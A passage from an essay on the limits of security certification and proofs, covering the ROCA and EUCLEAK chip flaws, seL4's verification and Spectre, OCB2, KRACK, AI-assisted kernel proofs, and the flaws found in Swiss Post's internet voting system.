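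The Estonian authorities had argued that breaking one card would cost €80,000 and breaking them all €60 billion, so large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable. Bernstein and Lange replied that the real costs were thousands of times lower. The total also mattered less than the officials implied, because a criminal could profit from breaking a few well-chosen cards. Bernstein and Lange had rebuilt the attack from the little its discoverers had announced, working out the main ideas within a day and producing fast attack software within a week. Their best guess was that serious attackers had been using the flaw for years, though they offered no direct evidence.

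The discoverers told Infineon about the flaw on 1 February 2017, more than eight months before they told the public. Infineon informed its customers and corrected the software together with the German certification body. A representative of Gemalto, which made Estonia's cards, claimed to have warned the country in June, but Estonian agencies told the newspaper Postimees that this warning was very vague and that they learned of the flaw from the Czech researchers in late August.

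Infineon's *Information on software update of RSA key generation function* attributes the attack to "advanced mathematical methods" and describes shortcuts for finding primes as common practice. It also says that nobody had known of any mathematical weakness and that certification had not revealed one. Ansper and Buldas likewise point out that such shortcuts had no known weaknesses when the chip was certified. The lack of known weaknesses is a poor excuse, because the method was unpublished and outside cryptographers had never had a chance to attack it. The mathematics behind the attack was about twenty years old, and in 2006 Marc Joye and Pascal Paillier published a similar shortcut without the flaw.

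Bernstein and Lange ask whether BSI never requested a justification for Infineon's method or accepted a faulty one. A journalist apparently questioned BSI and got no answer. The evaluation may have missed the flaw because the method is partly an algorithm, whose strength BSI does not rate, and partly code, which worked as intended.

### EUCLEAK: a calculation that took uneven time

A side-channel attack recovers a secret from physical signs, such as how long a chip takes to calculate or the radio waves it gives off. EUCLEAK is a side-channel attack on elliptic-curve signatures. Each signature uses a new secret number, and anyone who learns one of these numbers can compute the owner's private key. To sign, the chip performs a kind of division by the secret number, and with Infineon's software the time this took depended on the number. The software first multiplied the secret number by a random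 number to disguise it, but the random number was too small to hide it.

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports the discovery of the flaw. Roche, who works at NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, first worked out the attack on a programmable card that allowed the keys to be chosen. Roche then used it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites, which has a similar Infineon chip. The flaw had existed for more than 14 years. From 2010 to 2024, it went unnoticed through about 80 evaluations at the two highest AVA_VAN grades and nearly 30 shorter reviews of changes to certified products.

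The attacker has to open the device and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes. Roche then needed about a day of computing to extract the key, and expected that better software could do it in under an hour. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. Roche used a better oscilloscope on the YubiKey, which added about €30,000, but was confident the cheaper one would have been enough. An attacker may also need the victim's password, and has to repair the case so the owner doesn't notice.

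Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the problem as moderate, and Roche advises owners to keep using the keys. This is sensible, because most buyers are worried about remote phishing. But the certified threat model included skilled attackers with physical access to the chip, so EUCLEAK was a break even though it posed little risk to most owners.

Roche informed Infineon, Yubico and the German and French certification agencies in April 2024. Infineon had a working fix by late July, but most chips already in use could not receive it. Yubico was already replacing Infineon's software with its own, which it used in new keys from May. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI issued new certificates for three corrected products and was still analysing others. In heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, BSI said that German passports and identity cards were safe because none of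 them combined an Infineon chip with Infineon's cryptographic software.

Infineon offered Roche a corrected chip to examine. Roche declined because the correction would be hard to verify without the source code, and left the verification to the certification laboratories, which have access to the code.

### Why repeated evaluation did not help

If the 80 evaluations had been independent, the 3/*n* rule would put each one's chance of finding the flaw below about 4%. That estimate would be biased against the laboratories, since EUCLEAK is famous because they all missed it. The evaluations were probably also far from independent. The same version of Infineon's elliptic-curve software appears in four of the certificate series that Roche lists. When a laboratory evaluates a product built on a certified chip, it normally relies on the chip's earlier evaluation, and when a certificate comes up for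 renewal, it can concentrate on what has changed. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake in the first evaluation can carry over into all the later ones.

Evaluators learn about attacks from published research. Roche found no earlier side-channel attack on Infineon's division method, the extended Euclidean algorithm, and quotes a 2020 paper that considered it safe. A laboratory that tested the chip against known attacks would therefore have found nothing. But Infineon could have avoided the flaw without new research. STMicroelectronics, a rival, says its certified products use a different method that always takes the same time. A buyer could not have told from the two companies' certification grades which had been more careful.

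Limited time is a less convincing explanation. Roche's project took two years with long pauses, including one that began when Roche abandoned it in the summer of 2023 and ended early in 2024. A laboratory with a contract and a client waiting to sell a product can't easily take that long. But Roche spent much of the time working out what Infineon's software did, which a laboratory with the source code could have read. Roche also noticed the uneven timing early on, and some evaluators may have noticed it too and trusted the disguise. Outsiders can't find out because laboratories don't publish their working notes, and without those nobody can measure how much the reviewers overlapped.

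Nemec and colleagues put more of the blame on secrecy. Under the rating system, an attack earns more points if the design is hard to obtain, so a maker can improve its rating by keeping the design secret. Secrecy does make an attack harder, as Roche's two years show, but only the first attacker faces that difficulty, because everyone else can read the published attack. Secrecy also keeps away reviewers the maker hasn't hired. If Infineon had published its method for choosing primes in 2012, cryptographers would probably have objected quickly, given how little Bernstein and Lange needed to rebuild the attack.

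The evaluators who missed ROCA may have had less information than those who missed EUCLEAK. Nemec and colleagues, citing a 2015 BSI report, say that Infineon supplied its RSA software for certification only in compiled form, without source code. This seems to conflict with Roche's account of what laboratories see, though the BSI report may describe what Infineon delivered to customers rather than to the laboratory.

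### What certification still achieves

Defenders of certification can fairly say that the public hears only about its failures. When a laboratory finds a fault before a chip goes on sale, the maker repairs it and has no reason to announce it. Roche's work gives some indirect evidence that this happens. Roche first attacked the main elliptic-curve calculation, the obvious target, and found no weakness. The successful attack took two years of work on a less obvious step, so the easier attacks had probably already been blocked. The ROCA flaw is harder to excuse, because it let an attacker with a rented computer break a key without seeing the card.

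Certification also makes manufacturers' claims easier to compare. Two companies that use the same protection profile have to meet the same basic requirements, and a buyer without a laboratory can demand a certificate instead of relying on advertisements. The United States requires a certificate for many products used in national security systems. But *SoK* (2026), by an evaluator at an American laboratory, describes a wide gap between products that are "conformant on paper" and products that are "secure as deployed".

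The best data on whether certified products are safer come from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), whose team includes two of ROCA's discoverers. The team used software to read tens of thousands of certification documents and matched the products to a US government database of known vulnerabilities. Some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is encouraging, but the study compared certified products only with one another, so it cannot show that they are safer than similar products without certificates. The requirements also may not be the cause, because small, simple products can meet strict requirements more easily and have fewer places for a mistake.

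A 2024 regulation replaced the national certification schemes of European Union members with a common one. National agencies such as BSI issue the certificates at its "high" level. The regulation also requires certificate holders to assess newly discovered vulnerabilities and report on them, which should help customers hear about flaws like ROCA sooner. Evaluations still use the Common Criteria, and the maker still applies for the certificate.

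In April 2026 BSI issued a certificate under the new scheme, with the top AVA_VAN grade, for a family of Infineon chips on Roche's list. TÜV Informationstechnik, which had also tested one of the chips with the ROCA flaw, was the laboratory. Its evaluators now know about both attacks and can check for them. But the scheme does not require Infineon to publish its software, so an outsider looking for a third flaw would have to start much as Roche did, with a probe and a card.

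## The seL4 operating-system kernel: what a machine-checked proof covers

Anyone can download the operating-system kernel seL4 with a formal proof about its behaviour and have a computer check the proof again, whereas Infineon's customers had to rely on a laboratory's private examination. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It decides which program runs next and which memory each program may use, so one mistake in it can expose everything else on the computer.

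Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, one of seL4's creators, writes in *seL4* (2026) that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code and probably thousands of faults. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines, because it leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs and mainly keeps those programs apart. In 2009 the team finished proving that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires.

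### From the specification to the machine code

The specification describes what the kernel should do in response to each request, but not how. To link the specification to the code, the team defined a relation *R*(σ, *s*), which holds when the specification's state σ correctly describes the program's state *s*. They then proved that whenever *R*(σ, *s*) holds and the code can move from *s* to *s*′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ for which *R*(σ′, *s*′) holds. If the relation holds at the start, it holds after every step, and the code never does anything the specification forbids. The proof places no restrictions on the programs running on the kernel, so it covers hostile ones too. It also covers every input, including a single bad one among 2⁶⁴ that testers would almost certainly miss.

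*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, nine of which went into general tools. The first proof had 200,000 lines, enough to fill 3,500 printed pages by the estimate of Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it. The proofs have since grown to over a million lines. The paper puts the cost of the kernel and its first proof at $362 per line of code. The industry's rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, is $1,000 per line. Even EAL7, the highest level, does not require a formal link between the design and the code.

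Testing and student projects had found 16 faults in seL4's C code, and the proof found another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, one part of the code checked for zero, but the hardware uses the number 255 to mean "no interrupt".

seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that since 2009 nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. Over the same period, people found small faults in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. Since both kinds of code belong to the same small project, this is good evidence that the proof made a difference. But a mistake in the specification itself would not appear in this count, because code that faithfully carries out a bad specification has no defect by this measure.

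The team later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler that translates one into the other. It also proved that seL4 can stop one program from changing another's data, and in 2012 it finished a proof about secrecy. Suppose the system runs twice, differing at the start only in a secret in program T's memory. If the owner's policy forbids information to flow from T to program S, then S must observe exactly the same things in both runs, because any difference could reveal something about the secret.

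The secrecy proof revealed many routes for leaks, some of which surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The team closed most of them by restricting how owners may set up the system. For instance, programs must take turns on a fixed timetable, and the owner must switch off all interrupts except the timer's. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot count such restrictions among the side effects that users of a proof need to weigh. If an owner switches the interrupts back on, the verified code is unchanged, but the secrecy theorem no longer applies to it.

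### What the proof takes for granted

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions:

- About 340 lines of hand-written processor instructions, in the Arm version, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state.
- The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly.
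- The team has identified every condition needed for the kernel's own use of memory to be safe. Here the computer does not force the proof to be complete.
- No device writes directly to memory and overwrites the kernel.
- For secrecy only, the mathematical model of the machine includes every channel through which information can travel.

The proofs also apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, although a proof for several cores is in progress.

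An attacker could get in if any of these assumptions is false. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same memory locations so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring locations it has no permission to touch. The attack can work even if the kernel's code is perfect, because the memory chip does not behave as assumed in the proof. The seL4 Foundation describes the last assumption on the list as false. The proof covers the places where the kernel stores information, but not the time that operations take.

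### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will run next and starts running them. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results.

Suppose a program holds a list and checks that any position a user requests is inside it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will succeed, and then requests a position far outside the list, where a secret is stored. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret, say the number 83, and uses it to fetch item 83 from a second table. When the check fails, the processor cancels the work, but item 83 stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker measures how long each item in the table takes to load, finds that item 83 loads unusually quickly, and learns that the secret is 83.

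Spectre disproved the assumption that seL4's model included every channel through which secrets could leak. The steps of the proof were still correct, the code still matched its specification, and secrets still could not leak through the channels in the model. Klein and colleagues had warned four years earlier that none of their models dealt with time, and that the theorem therefore covered very little about timing.

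Böhme uses seL4 and Spectre as an example of a security requirement that people recognised only after an attack. This seems only half right, because researchers had known about timing leaks for decades. The surprise was how much a processor's wrong guesses could leak. The seL4 team had said in print that its threat model left out timing, so Spectre did not break seL4's stated claim. But an owner who had heard only that seL4 was "proved to protect confidentiality" could still have lost a key.

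The team had already begun work on the missing part. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed that the kernel divide the large caches between programs and empty the small ones whenever it switches programs. It would then wait until a fixed moment before starting the next program, so that the time spent emptying those caches reveals nothing. Ge built this into an experimental version of seL4 and found that it worked where the hardware allowed it. But the Arm and x86 processors Ge tested lacked instructions for clearing some of their internal memory, so the kernel could not close every channel.

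A proof therefore needs a new agreement with chip designers about what the hardware must do. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof was possible for hardware that keeps to one, and *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) set out to build that proof on seL4's existing secrecy proofs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that a research processor now has the missing features.

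By September 2026, more than eight years after Spectre, nobody had finished a proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks. In the talk *Where are we with Time Protection?* (2026), Sison explained that the team had changed its approach because the original plan would have broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places. The talk also described an attempt to clear the large cache without a proper instruction for doing so, by loading other data to push the old contents out. Information still leaked because the cache discarded data more or less at random. A finished proof will cover only chips that conform to the agreement.

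### A helicopter with the attackers already inside

From 2012 to 2017, the US military research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS to test whether proved software could protect real vehicles. One was Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt the software on its mission computer to run on seL4. This computer communicates with the ground and controls equipment such as the camera.

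In 2015 a red team spent six weeks trying to take over the helicopter. The team began with control of one compartment of the computer, which held non-essential software, so it had more access than a real attacker could expect. It could not get out of that compartment or disrupt the helicopter's operation. Earlier in the programme, red teams had easily taken over vehicles running ordinary software.

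One team's failure is very weak evidence by itself. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, a single failed attempt is consistent with as many as 95% of equally good teams succeeding. But the proof was already a strong reason to expect the team to fail. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, therefore found the result unsurprising, though she thought it was still worth checking.

The test was useful mainly because it could expose faults that the proof doesn't cover. The team could have escaped if the engineers had set up the compartments wrongly, if a device could write to the kernel's memory, or if the start-up code had a fault. At the 2026 seL4 conference, the former White House official Anjana Rajan warned that every component can behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). A red team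 attacks the whole system, but this one was trying to control an aircraft, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether secrets leak through timing. The same is true of a 2021 hacking conference where DARPA invited visitors to steal a drone and, Heiser reports, nobody compromised its seL4-based system.

### OCB2 and KRACK

The seL4 proof was correct, and the team behind it had published the gap in its assumptions. Two other cases failed in ways that no list of assumptions would have revealed.

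OCB2 encrypts a message and attaches a tag that should expose any tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof of security, and it later became part of an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge a message after seeing the encryption of only one other message.

The attack takes only a few lines. Write *E* for the encryption of a single block under the secret key, *L* for a secret number that changes with each message, and ℓ for a public constant that gives the length of a full block. The symbol ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that anything combined with itself cancels out. OCB2 encrypts a message with blocks *M*₁ and *M*₂ as

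*C*₁ = 2*L* ⊕ *E*(2*L* ⊕ *M*₁) and *C*₂ = *M*₂ ⊕ *E*(4*L* ⊕ ℓ).

The attacker arranges for someone to encrypt a message whose first block is ℓ, then sends the receiver a one-block message, *C*₁ ⊕ ℓ. The receiver treats this as a final block and decrypts it by combining it with *E*(2*L* ⊕ ℓ), which equals *C*₁ ⊕ 2*L*. The result is 2*L* ⊕ ℓ. The correct tag for a one-block message *M* is *E*(6*L* ⊕ *M*), and in this arithmetic 6*L* = 2*L* ⊕ 4*L*. The receiver therefore expects the tag

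*E*(6*L* ⊕ 2*L* ⊕ ℓ) = *E*(4*L* ⊕ ℓ) = *M*₂ ⊕ *C*₂.

The attacker knows both *M*₂ and *C*₂, so can supply the tag, and the receiver accepts the forgery.

Rogaway's proof relied on the scheme never using the same multiple of *L* for both an ordinary block and a final one, but here the scheme uses 2*L* for both. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to read secret messages. The mistake had gone unnoticed for 14 years in a proof that people checked by hand. A program like the one that checks seL4's proofs would have rejected the faulty step.

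Such a program would not have helped with KRACK, an attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017. When a phone joins a protected network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on a key. A proof from 2005 had shown that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part, and both statements remained true despite the attack.

The attacker in KRACK never learns the key. Instead, they block the phone's last reply, so the router sends its third message again. The phone then installs the same key a second time and resets its packet counter. Wi-Fi encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits made from the key and the counter, so after a reset the phone uses the same stream twice. If packets *p* and *q* share a stream *k*, then

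(*p* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*q* ⊕ *k*) = *p* ⊕ *q*,

and an attacker who can guess one packet can read the other. The proof did not cover when the phone installs the key, or how often. A computer would have certified it as correct, and the networks would have been just as vulnerable.

### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have criticised security proofs since 2004. In Böhme's summary, they object that cryptographers advertise the proofs' guarantees as final, and they give examples of incorrect proofs, idealised models, broken assumptions and inadequate definitions.

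One of their criticisms is that a proof can be correct but too weak to be useful. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a hard mathematical problem. Suppose it turns an attack of *t* steps into a solution of 2⁴⁰ × *t* steps, and the problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps to solve. The proof then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸⁸ steps. If the conversion multiplied the number of steps by 2¹³⁰ instead, the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing. Someone who reads only that the scheme is "provably secure" can't tell which case applies.

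Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist, replied that Koblitz and Menezes's best examples came from people misreading proofs, which was no reason to think less of the proofs. Other defenders, such as Jonathan Katz, stressed that a proof forces designers to state exactly what they claim and assume. Designers without a proof still make assumptions, but reviewers have to guess them. Defenders can also point to OAEP, a widely used way of preparing messages for RSA. In 2001 Victor Shoup found a gap in its proof, and other cryptographers soon proved it secure for RSA by another argument. Reviewers could find and repair the gap because the designers had written the argument down.

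The two sides disagree more about what cryptographers should call their work than about how they should do it. Koblitz and Menezes do not want designers to stop writing proofs, and few of their opponents think a proof is enough to show that a product is safe. The critics seem right to object to the term "provably secure", since buyers will naturally take it as a promise about the product. But the defenders also seem right to support writing proofs, because KRACK would have been no harder to carry out without the 2005 proof.

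Computer checking answers only the complaint about incorrect proofs, though it also weakens an older objection. In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification would fail. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading and discussing its proof, and that nobody would do that for long, dull proofs about software. Nobody needs to read seL4's million lines of proof, because a small program checks them. But people still have to read the theorem and decide whether it is the one they need.

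### A proof in 102 days

With AI, proofs take much less work to produce. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe using AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof. Even if both researchers worked on it full time, that is about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the part of seL4's first proof that was specific to seL4.

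The xv6 proof also covers parts that the seL4 proof assumes are correct, including the start-up code and the hand-written processor instructions, and it allows for several processor cores. A proof checker checked what the agents wrote, as with the Lean proofs of Anthropic's lattice results, so the researchers did not have to read it. But they had to design much of the plan and the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

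Researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official mathematical model of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct. If they had missed the bug in the model, the checker would have accepted a proof about a slightly different machine from the one the model was meant to describe.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem is easy to read, so its limits are easy to see. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the theorem guarantees that the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. A computer that never prints anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran the system to check that it responds. They also point out that their theorems do not rule out one program leaking data to another, so having a newer proof that covers more of the code is not by itself a reason to choose xv6 over seL4 for keeping secrets.

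Many more such proofs are likely. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, is working with the makers of the Signal messaging app to verify the app's protocol and code, partly with AI. A draft European standard for operating systems now lists formal verification among the accepted ways to reduce security risks, according to the seL4 Foundation. Before that change, the maker of a formally verified kernel would have had to supply weaker evidence as well, such as a scan for memory errors. Evaluators who accept a proof in place of such evidence will have to judge whether its theorem covers the attacks that matter to buyers. If an AI wrote the theorem as well as the proof, evaluators should be especially careful, because a weak theorem is easier to prove.

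One way to test a specification is to build on it. Researchers trying to verify a library of programs that runs on seL4 needed the kernel to behave as its manual describes, but Sison explains that nobody had proved this. For example, the manual describes what happens when a program waits for a signal from another, but the existing proofs did not establish everything the waiting program relies on. The seL4 team had maintained its proofs for well over a decade, yet this gap became clear only when someone needed the missing theorem. With AI, researchers can attempt many more such proofs. Building on the specification would not have revealed timing leaks, because a program can behave exactly as its manual describes and still take different amounts of time for different secrets.

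## Swiss internet voting: what commissioned reviewers missed

The security proof of a Swiss internet voting system relied on an assumption that was false in the program, and the official audits did not catch it. Swiss cantons, which run the country's votes, have run online voting trials since 2004, mostly for citizens living abroad, whose postal ballots often arrive too late. From 2016 four cantons used a system that Scytl, a Spanish company, had built for Swiss Post, the national postal service. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a new version that cantons could offer to all their voters, and it published the code in February 2019. Within five weeks, outsiders showed that someone running the system could change votes and still produce mathematical evidence that the count was correct.

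### What the system promised

Before a vote, each voter receives a sheet in the post with a secret code for every possible answer. After they vote online, the screen shows the codes for the answers that arrived. If malicious software on the voter's computer has changed a "yes" to a "no", the wrong code should appear. Swiss law calls this individual verifiability. The new version also had to offer universal verifiability, in which the computers that count the votes produce proofs that they counted correctly, for auditors to check.

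Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that federal rules required these checks to expose any change to the votes as long as at least one server-side component was honest. An attacker might control all the others, perhaps with help from the people who ran them. However, everyone had to trust the office that printed the code sheets, because it saw every code.

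Commissioned reviewers had already examined Scytl's design. Basin and Capkun (2017), in *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, reported on an audit that lasted from January to May of that year. The auditors first found five conflicts with the federal requirements, then concluded that the proofs conformed after Scytl and Swiss Post substantially revised their documents. A month later the accounting firm KPMG issued a certificate for the infrastructure and operation of the voting system, according to a list of documents kept by the University of Fribourg. The new version was going through certification when Swiss Post published its code.

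### A number that nobody should know

The system has to separate each vote from the voter's name before anyone decrypts it. A series of mix servers does this. Each server shuffles the encrypted votes and encrypts them again, so that nobody can match the votes going in with those coming out. A dishonest server could replace some votes during this step, so each server must prove that it has put out the same votes it took in, without revealing the new order.

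The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes certain numbers, then faces a challenge it could not predict, and has to give answers that agree with the numbers in the envelopes. To commit to a number *a*, it picks a random number *r* and publishes

*H*ʳ*G*ᵃ,

where *H* and *G* are public parameters and the arithmetic wraps round at a very large prime. To open the envelope, it reveals *a* and *r*. The server can't change its mind later unless it knows a number *e* for which *G* = *Hᵉ*. If it does know *e*, it can open the same envelope to show any other number *b*, by announcing *r* + *e*(*a* − *b*) in place of *r*. For example, suppose *e* is 5 and the server committed to 3 with *r* = 10. It has published *H* to the power 25. It can now claim that it committed to 1 with *r* = 20, because 20 + 5 × 1 is also 25.

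In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019), Lewis, Pereira and Teague found that Scytl's program created each parameter by raising a fixed number to a random power. Anyone who kept those powers could calculate *e*, and each mix server generated its own parameters. The security of the count therefore depended on every server deleting the powers it had used. Dual EC had the same weakness, and the remedy for both is to derive the parameters from a public phrase so that auditors can repeat the calculation.

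To demonstrate the flaw, Lewis and colleagues published false proofs that passed verification. In one, the first mix server replaces votes after learning the random numbers that voters' computers used to encrypt them. It could get these numbers from malicious software on the computers, a possibility the threat model allowed for. In another, the last server doesn't need the random numbers, but the attack works only if someone has set up the election's parameters in a particular way. Auditors who followed the official procedure would have accepted both counts.

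Scytl's security proof did not reveal the flaw because it assumed that the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error. Basin and Capkun may also have been right about the documents they audited, since their summary covers models and proofs and does not mention the code.

In *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, Swiss Post said that the error had already come to light in 2017 but that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Haines and colleagues later heard that the system already contained code for generating the parameters properly, but that the program did not use it. As far as they knew, none of the official audits had noticed this. If both accounts are right, the reviews failed mainly because nobody went back to confirm that the repair worked.

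### "Help from several insiders"

Swiss Post replied that an attacker would need control over its secured computers and "help from several insiders with specialist knowledge". Scytl called such attacks "highly unlikely – not to say impossible", according to the University of Fribourg.

This reply deserves some weight as an estimate of the danger to a real election, because no canton had used the new version in a real vote and taking over Swiss Post's servers would have been hard. But Swiss Post had offered a system in which voters would not have to trust the people running the servers, so it could not defend the design by saying that the servers were hard to take over. The threat model already included the attacker described in the reply, so the flaw was a break. The Federal Chancellery, which authorises the trials, reached the same conclusion in *Release of source code leads to discovery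 of flaw* (2019), published on the day of the announcement. It said that the system did not meet the legal requirements because nobody could detect tampering with the votes.

More flaws appeared before the end of March. One was in how the program produced the unpredictable challenge. A server can make its own challenge by hashing the start of its proof, but it has to include every value the proof is about. Scytl's program left some out, so a cheat could calculate the challenge first and then choose the missing values to fit it. A corrupt server could use this to turn valid votes into nonsense and produce a false proof that it had decrypted them correctly. Officials would probably have noticed the nonsense votes, but the formal verification would still have passed.

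The older version, which the four cantons had been using since 2016, had a related mistake that let malicious software on a voter's computer submit a nonsense vote and still show the voter the right codes. Swiss Post (2019) ruled out past manipulation, because invalid votes would have shown up when officials decrypted the ballot box. It withheld the system from the vote of 19 May, and in July it abandoned the older version. Geneva had already shut down its own system, so no canton could offer online voting any longer. Haines and colleagues report that flaws they had described were also in Scytl software that New South Wales, in Australia, was then using in an election. Outsiders had not been free to study that code.

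### Three thousand attackers and three small teams

From 25 February to 24 March 2019, Swiss Post also ran a public intrusion test. More than 3,000 people tried to attack the new system, but none got in or changed a vote. A few specialists found the serious flaws by reading the code. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each discovered the shuffle flaw independently of Lewis, Pereira and Teague.

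Those three discoveries in five weeks suggest that the flaw was not hard to see for someone who knew how such proofs work. The official reviews probably missed it because nobody with that knowledge examined the relevant part of the code. The 3,000 attackers tried to break into the servers from outside, whereas the flaw could help only somebody who already controlled one.

Lewis and her colleagues were uncommissioned reviewers who declined to register for access to the code. Swiss Post's terms barred participants from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the company about it. The team downloaded a copy that was circulating online, and others with official access confirmed that it was genuine. Swiss law gave anyone the right to examine the code, run it and publish studies of it. Haines and colleagues argue that without such a law, only people who want to exploit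 flaws have a reason to look for them. That is too strong, because researchers also examine secret products to advance their careers, as the discoverers of ROCA and EUCLEAK did. But it took Roche two years to attack a chip without the source code.

### Examiners chosen by the government

In the Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), federal and cantonal officials admitted that the existing control and certification processes had not detected the flaws. The officials had consulted outside experts in a written discussion of more than 700 contributions. The experts did not consider certification very important. They wanted the federal government or an independent committee to choose examiners with the necessary expertise, and cryptographers to read the code as well as the protocol. They also recommended publishing the code without a confidentiality agreement and paying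 rewards for errors found in the code and documents, not just for successful intrusions.

The new rules adopted much of this advice. Previously the cantons had to arrange an independent examination of the system. Under an ordinance of the Federal Chancellery (2022), the Chancellery itself commissions examiners for the protocol, the software, the infrastructure and the defences against intruders. Swiss Post therefore does not choose its main examiners, whereas a chip maker hires the laboratory that evaluates its product. The examiners' reports are public, and Swiss Post publishes how it will resolve each finding.

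The Chancellery also hired some of the system's critics. It asked Pereira and Teague to examine the older version in 2019, and Haines later became an examiner of the new one. Commissioned reviewers get better access and must cover the dull parts of a system, but the client decides what they examine and when they must finish. Uncommissioned reviewers can pursue whatever looks suspicious to them, but nobody can require them to examine anything. Lewis and colleagues, for example, said they had studied only one isolated part of the code.

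The first official examination began in July 2021. Swissinfo reported that the examiners praised the source code and failed in all their attempts to break in, but found flaws in the cryptographic protocol and gaps in the documentation. The following year, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry showed in *A privacy attack on the Swiss Post e-voting system* (2022) that dishonest authorities could pick voters and learn how they had voted. The attack worked even if as many authorities were honest as the design required. Researchers found this before any canton used the rebuilt system.

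Trials resumed in June 2023, and examiners kept finding problems. Haines (2024), in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3*, described a flaw that had for several years allowed an attacker within the threat model to remove entire ballot boxes from the result without detection. A recent change had introduced another flaw, which threatened vote secrecy, although the checks would have exposed anyone who used it. Haines also found a contradiction in the proof of vote secrecy. One step required an honest server to use a key that it no longer had after an earlier step. Haines thought that the votes were secret anyway, but that the proof did not establish it.

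Haines reported that the program was maturing faster than its specification and proofs, which still did not comply with the ordinance. The trials continued anyway. Publishing a report lets voters see that an examiner has objected, but officials still decide how much the objection matters.

### The record up to 2026

Swiss Post now has to repeat the public intrusion test. Its *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test July 2024* (2024) lists one confirmed minor finding out of four. In 2025 the company again confirmed just one, which did not affect security, and paid 500 francs. According to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026), people connected to the 2026 test from 5,479 internet addresses, about twice as many as the year before, and sent in 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six of them and paid 38,000 francs. The most serious flaw could have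 made the voting server unavailable, but would not have affected votes already cast.

Nobody has broken into the electronic ballot box in any of these tests, which is useful evidence about outside attackers, at least those willing to work for a reward of up to €230,000. It is much weaker evidence about corrupt insiders, because nobody broke in during the 2019 test either, even though the system's proofs of a correct count were worthless at the time.

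In the worst failure since the relaunch, which did not involve cryptanalysis, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes on 8 March 2026. Officials tried three USB sticks, all with the correct code, but none worked, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel*. IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026) reports that decryption worked in the other three trial cantons and that the missing votes could not have changed any result. The Chancellery nevertheless acknowledged that the voters' political rights had been violated. Prosecutors began investigating suspected electoral fraud, and Basel suspended its trial until the end of the year.

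Basel's officials blamed the canton's handling of the sticks, not Swiss Post's system. In Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*, the political scientist Michael Hermann objects that a secure system should not allow such a human error. The officials are right if "the system" means the software, but a voter has more reason to agree with Hermann, since the votes went uncounted either way. Verifiability is meant to reveal whether someone has changed the votes, and it can't recover them once the keys fail.

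Other cantons still wanted to offer online voting. Netzwoche's *Neuenburg plant E-Voting-Comeback* (2026) reported in June that Neuchâtel planned to rejoin the trials for the November vote if the federal government approved. Geneva, which once ran its own system, has decided to use Swiss Post's and could hold its first votes on it from June 2027, according to Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026).

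### How many reviewers are enough?

The Swiss government could keep hiring examiners for ever, so it needs some idea of what each additional one achieves. Suppose that each reviewer has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that their successes are independent. The chance that *k* reviewers all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

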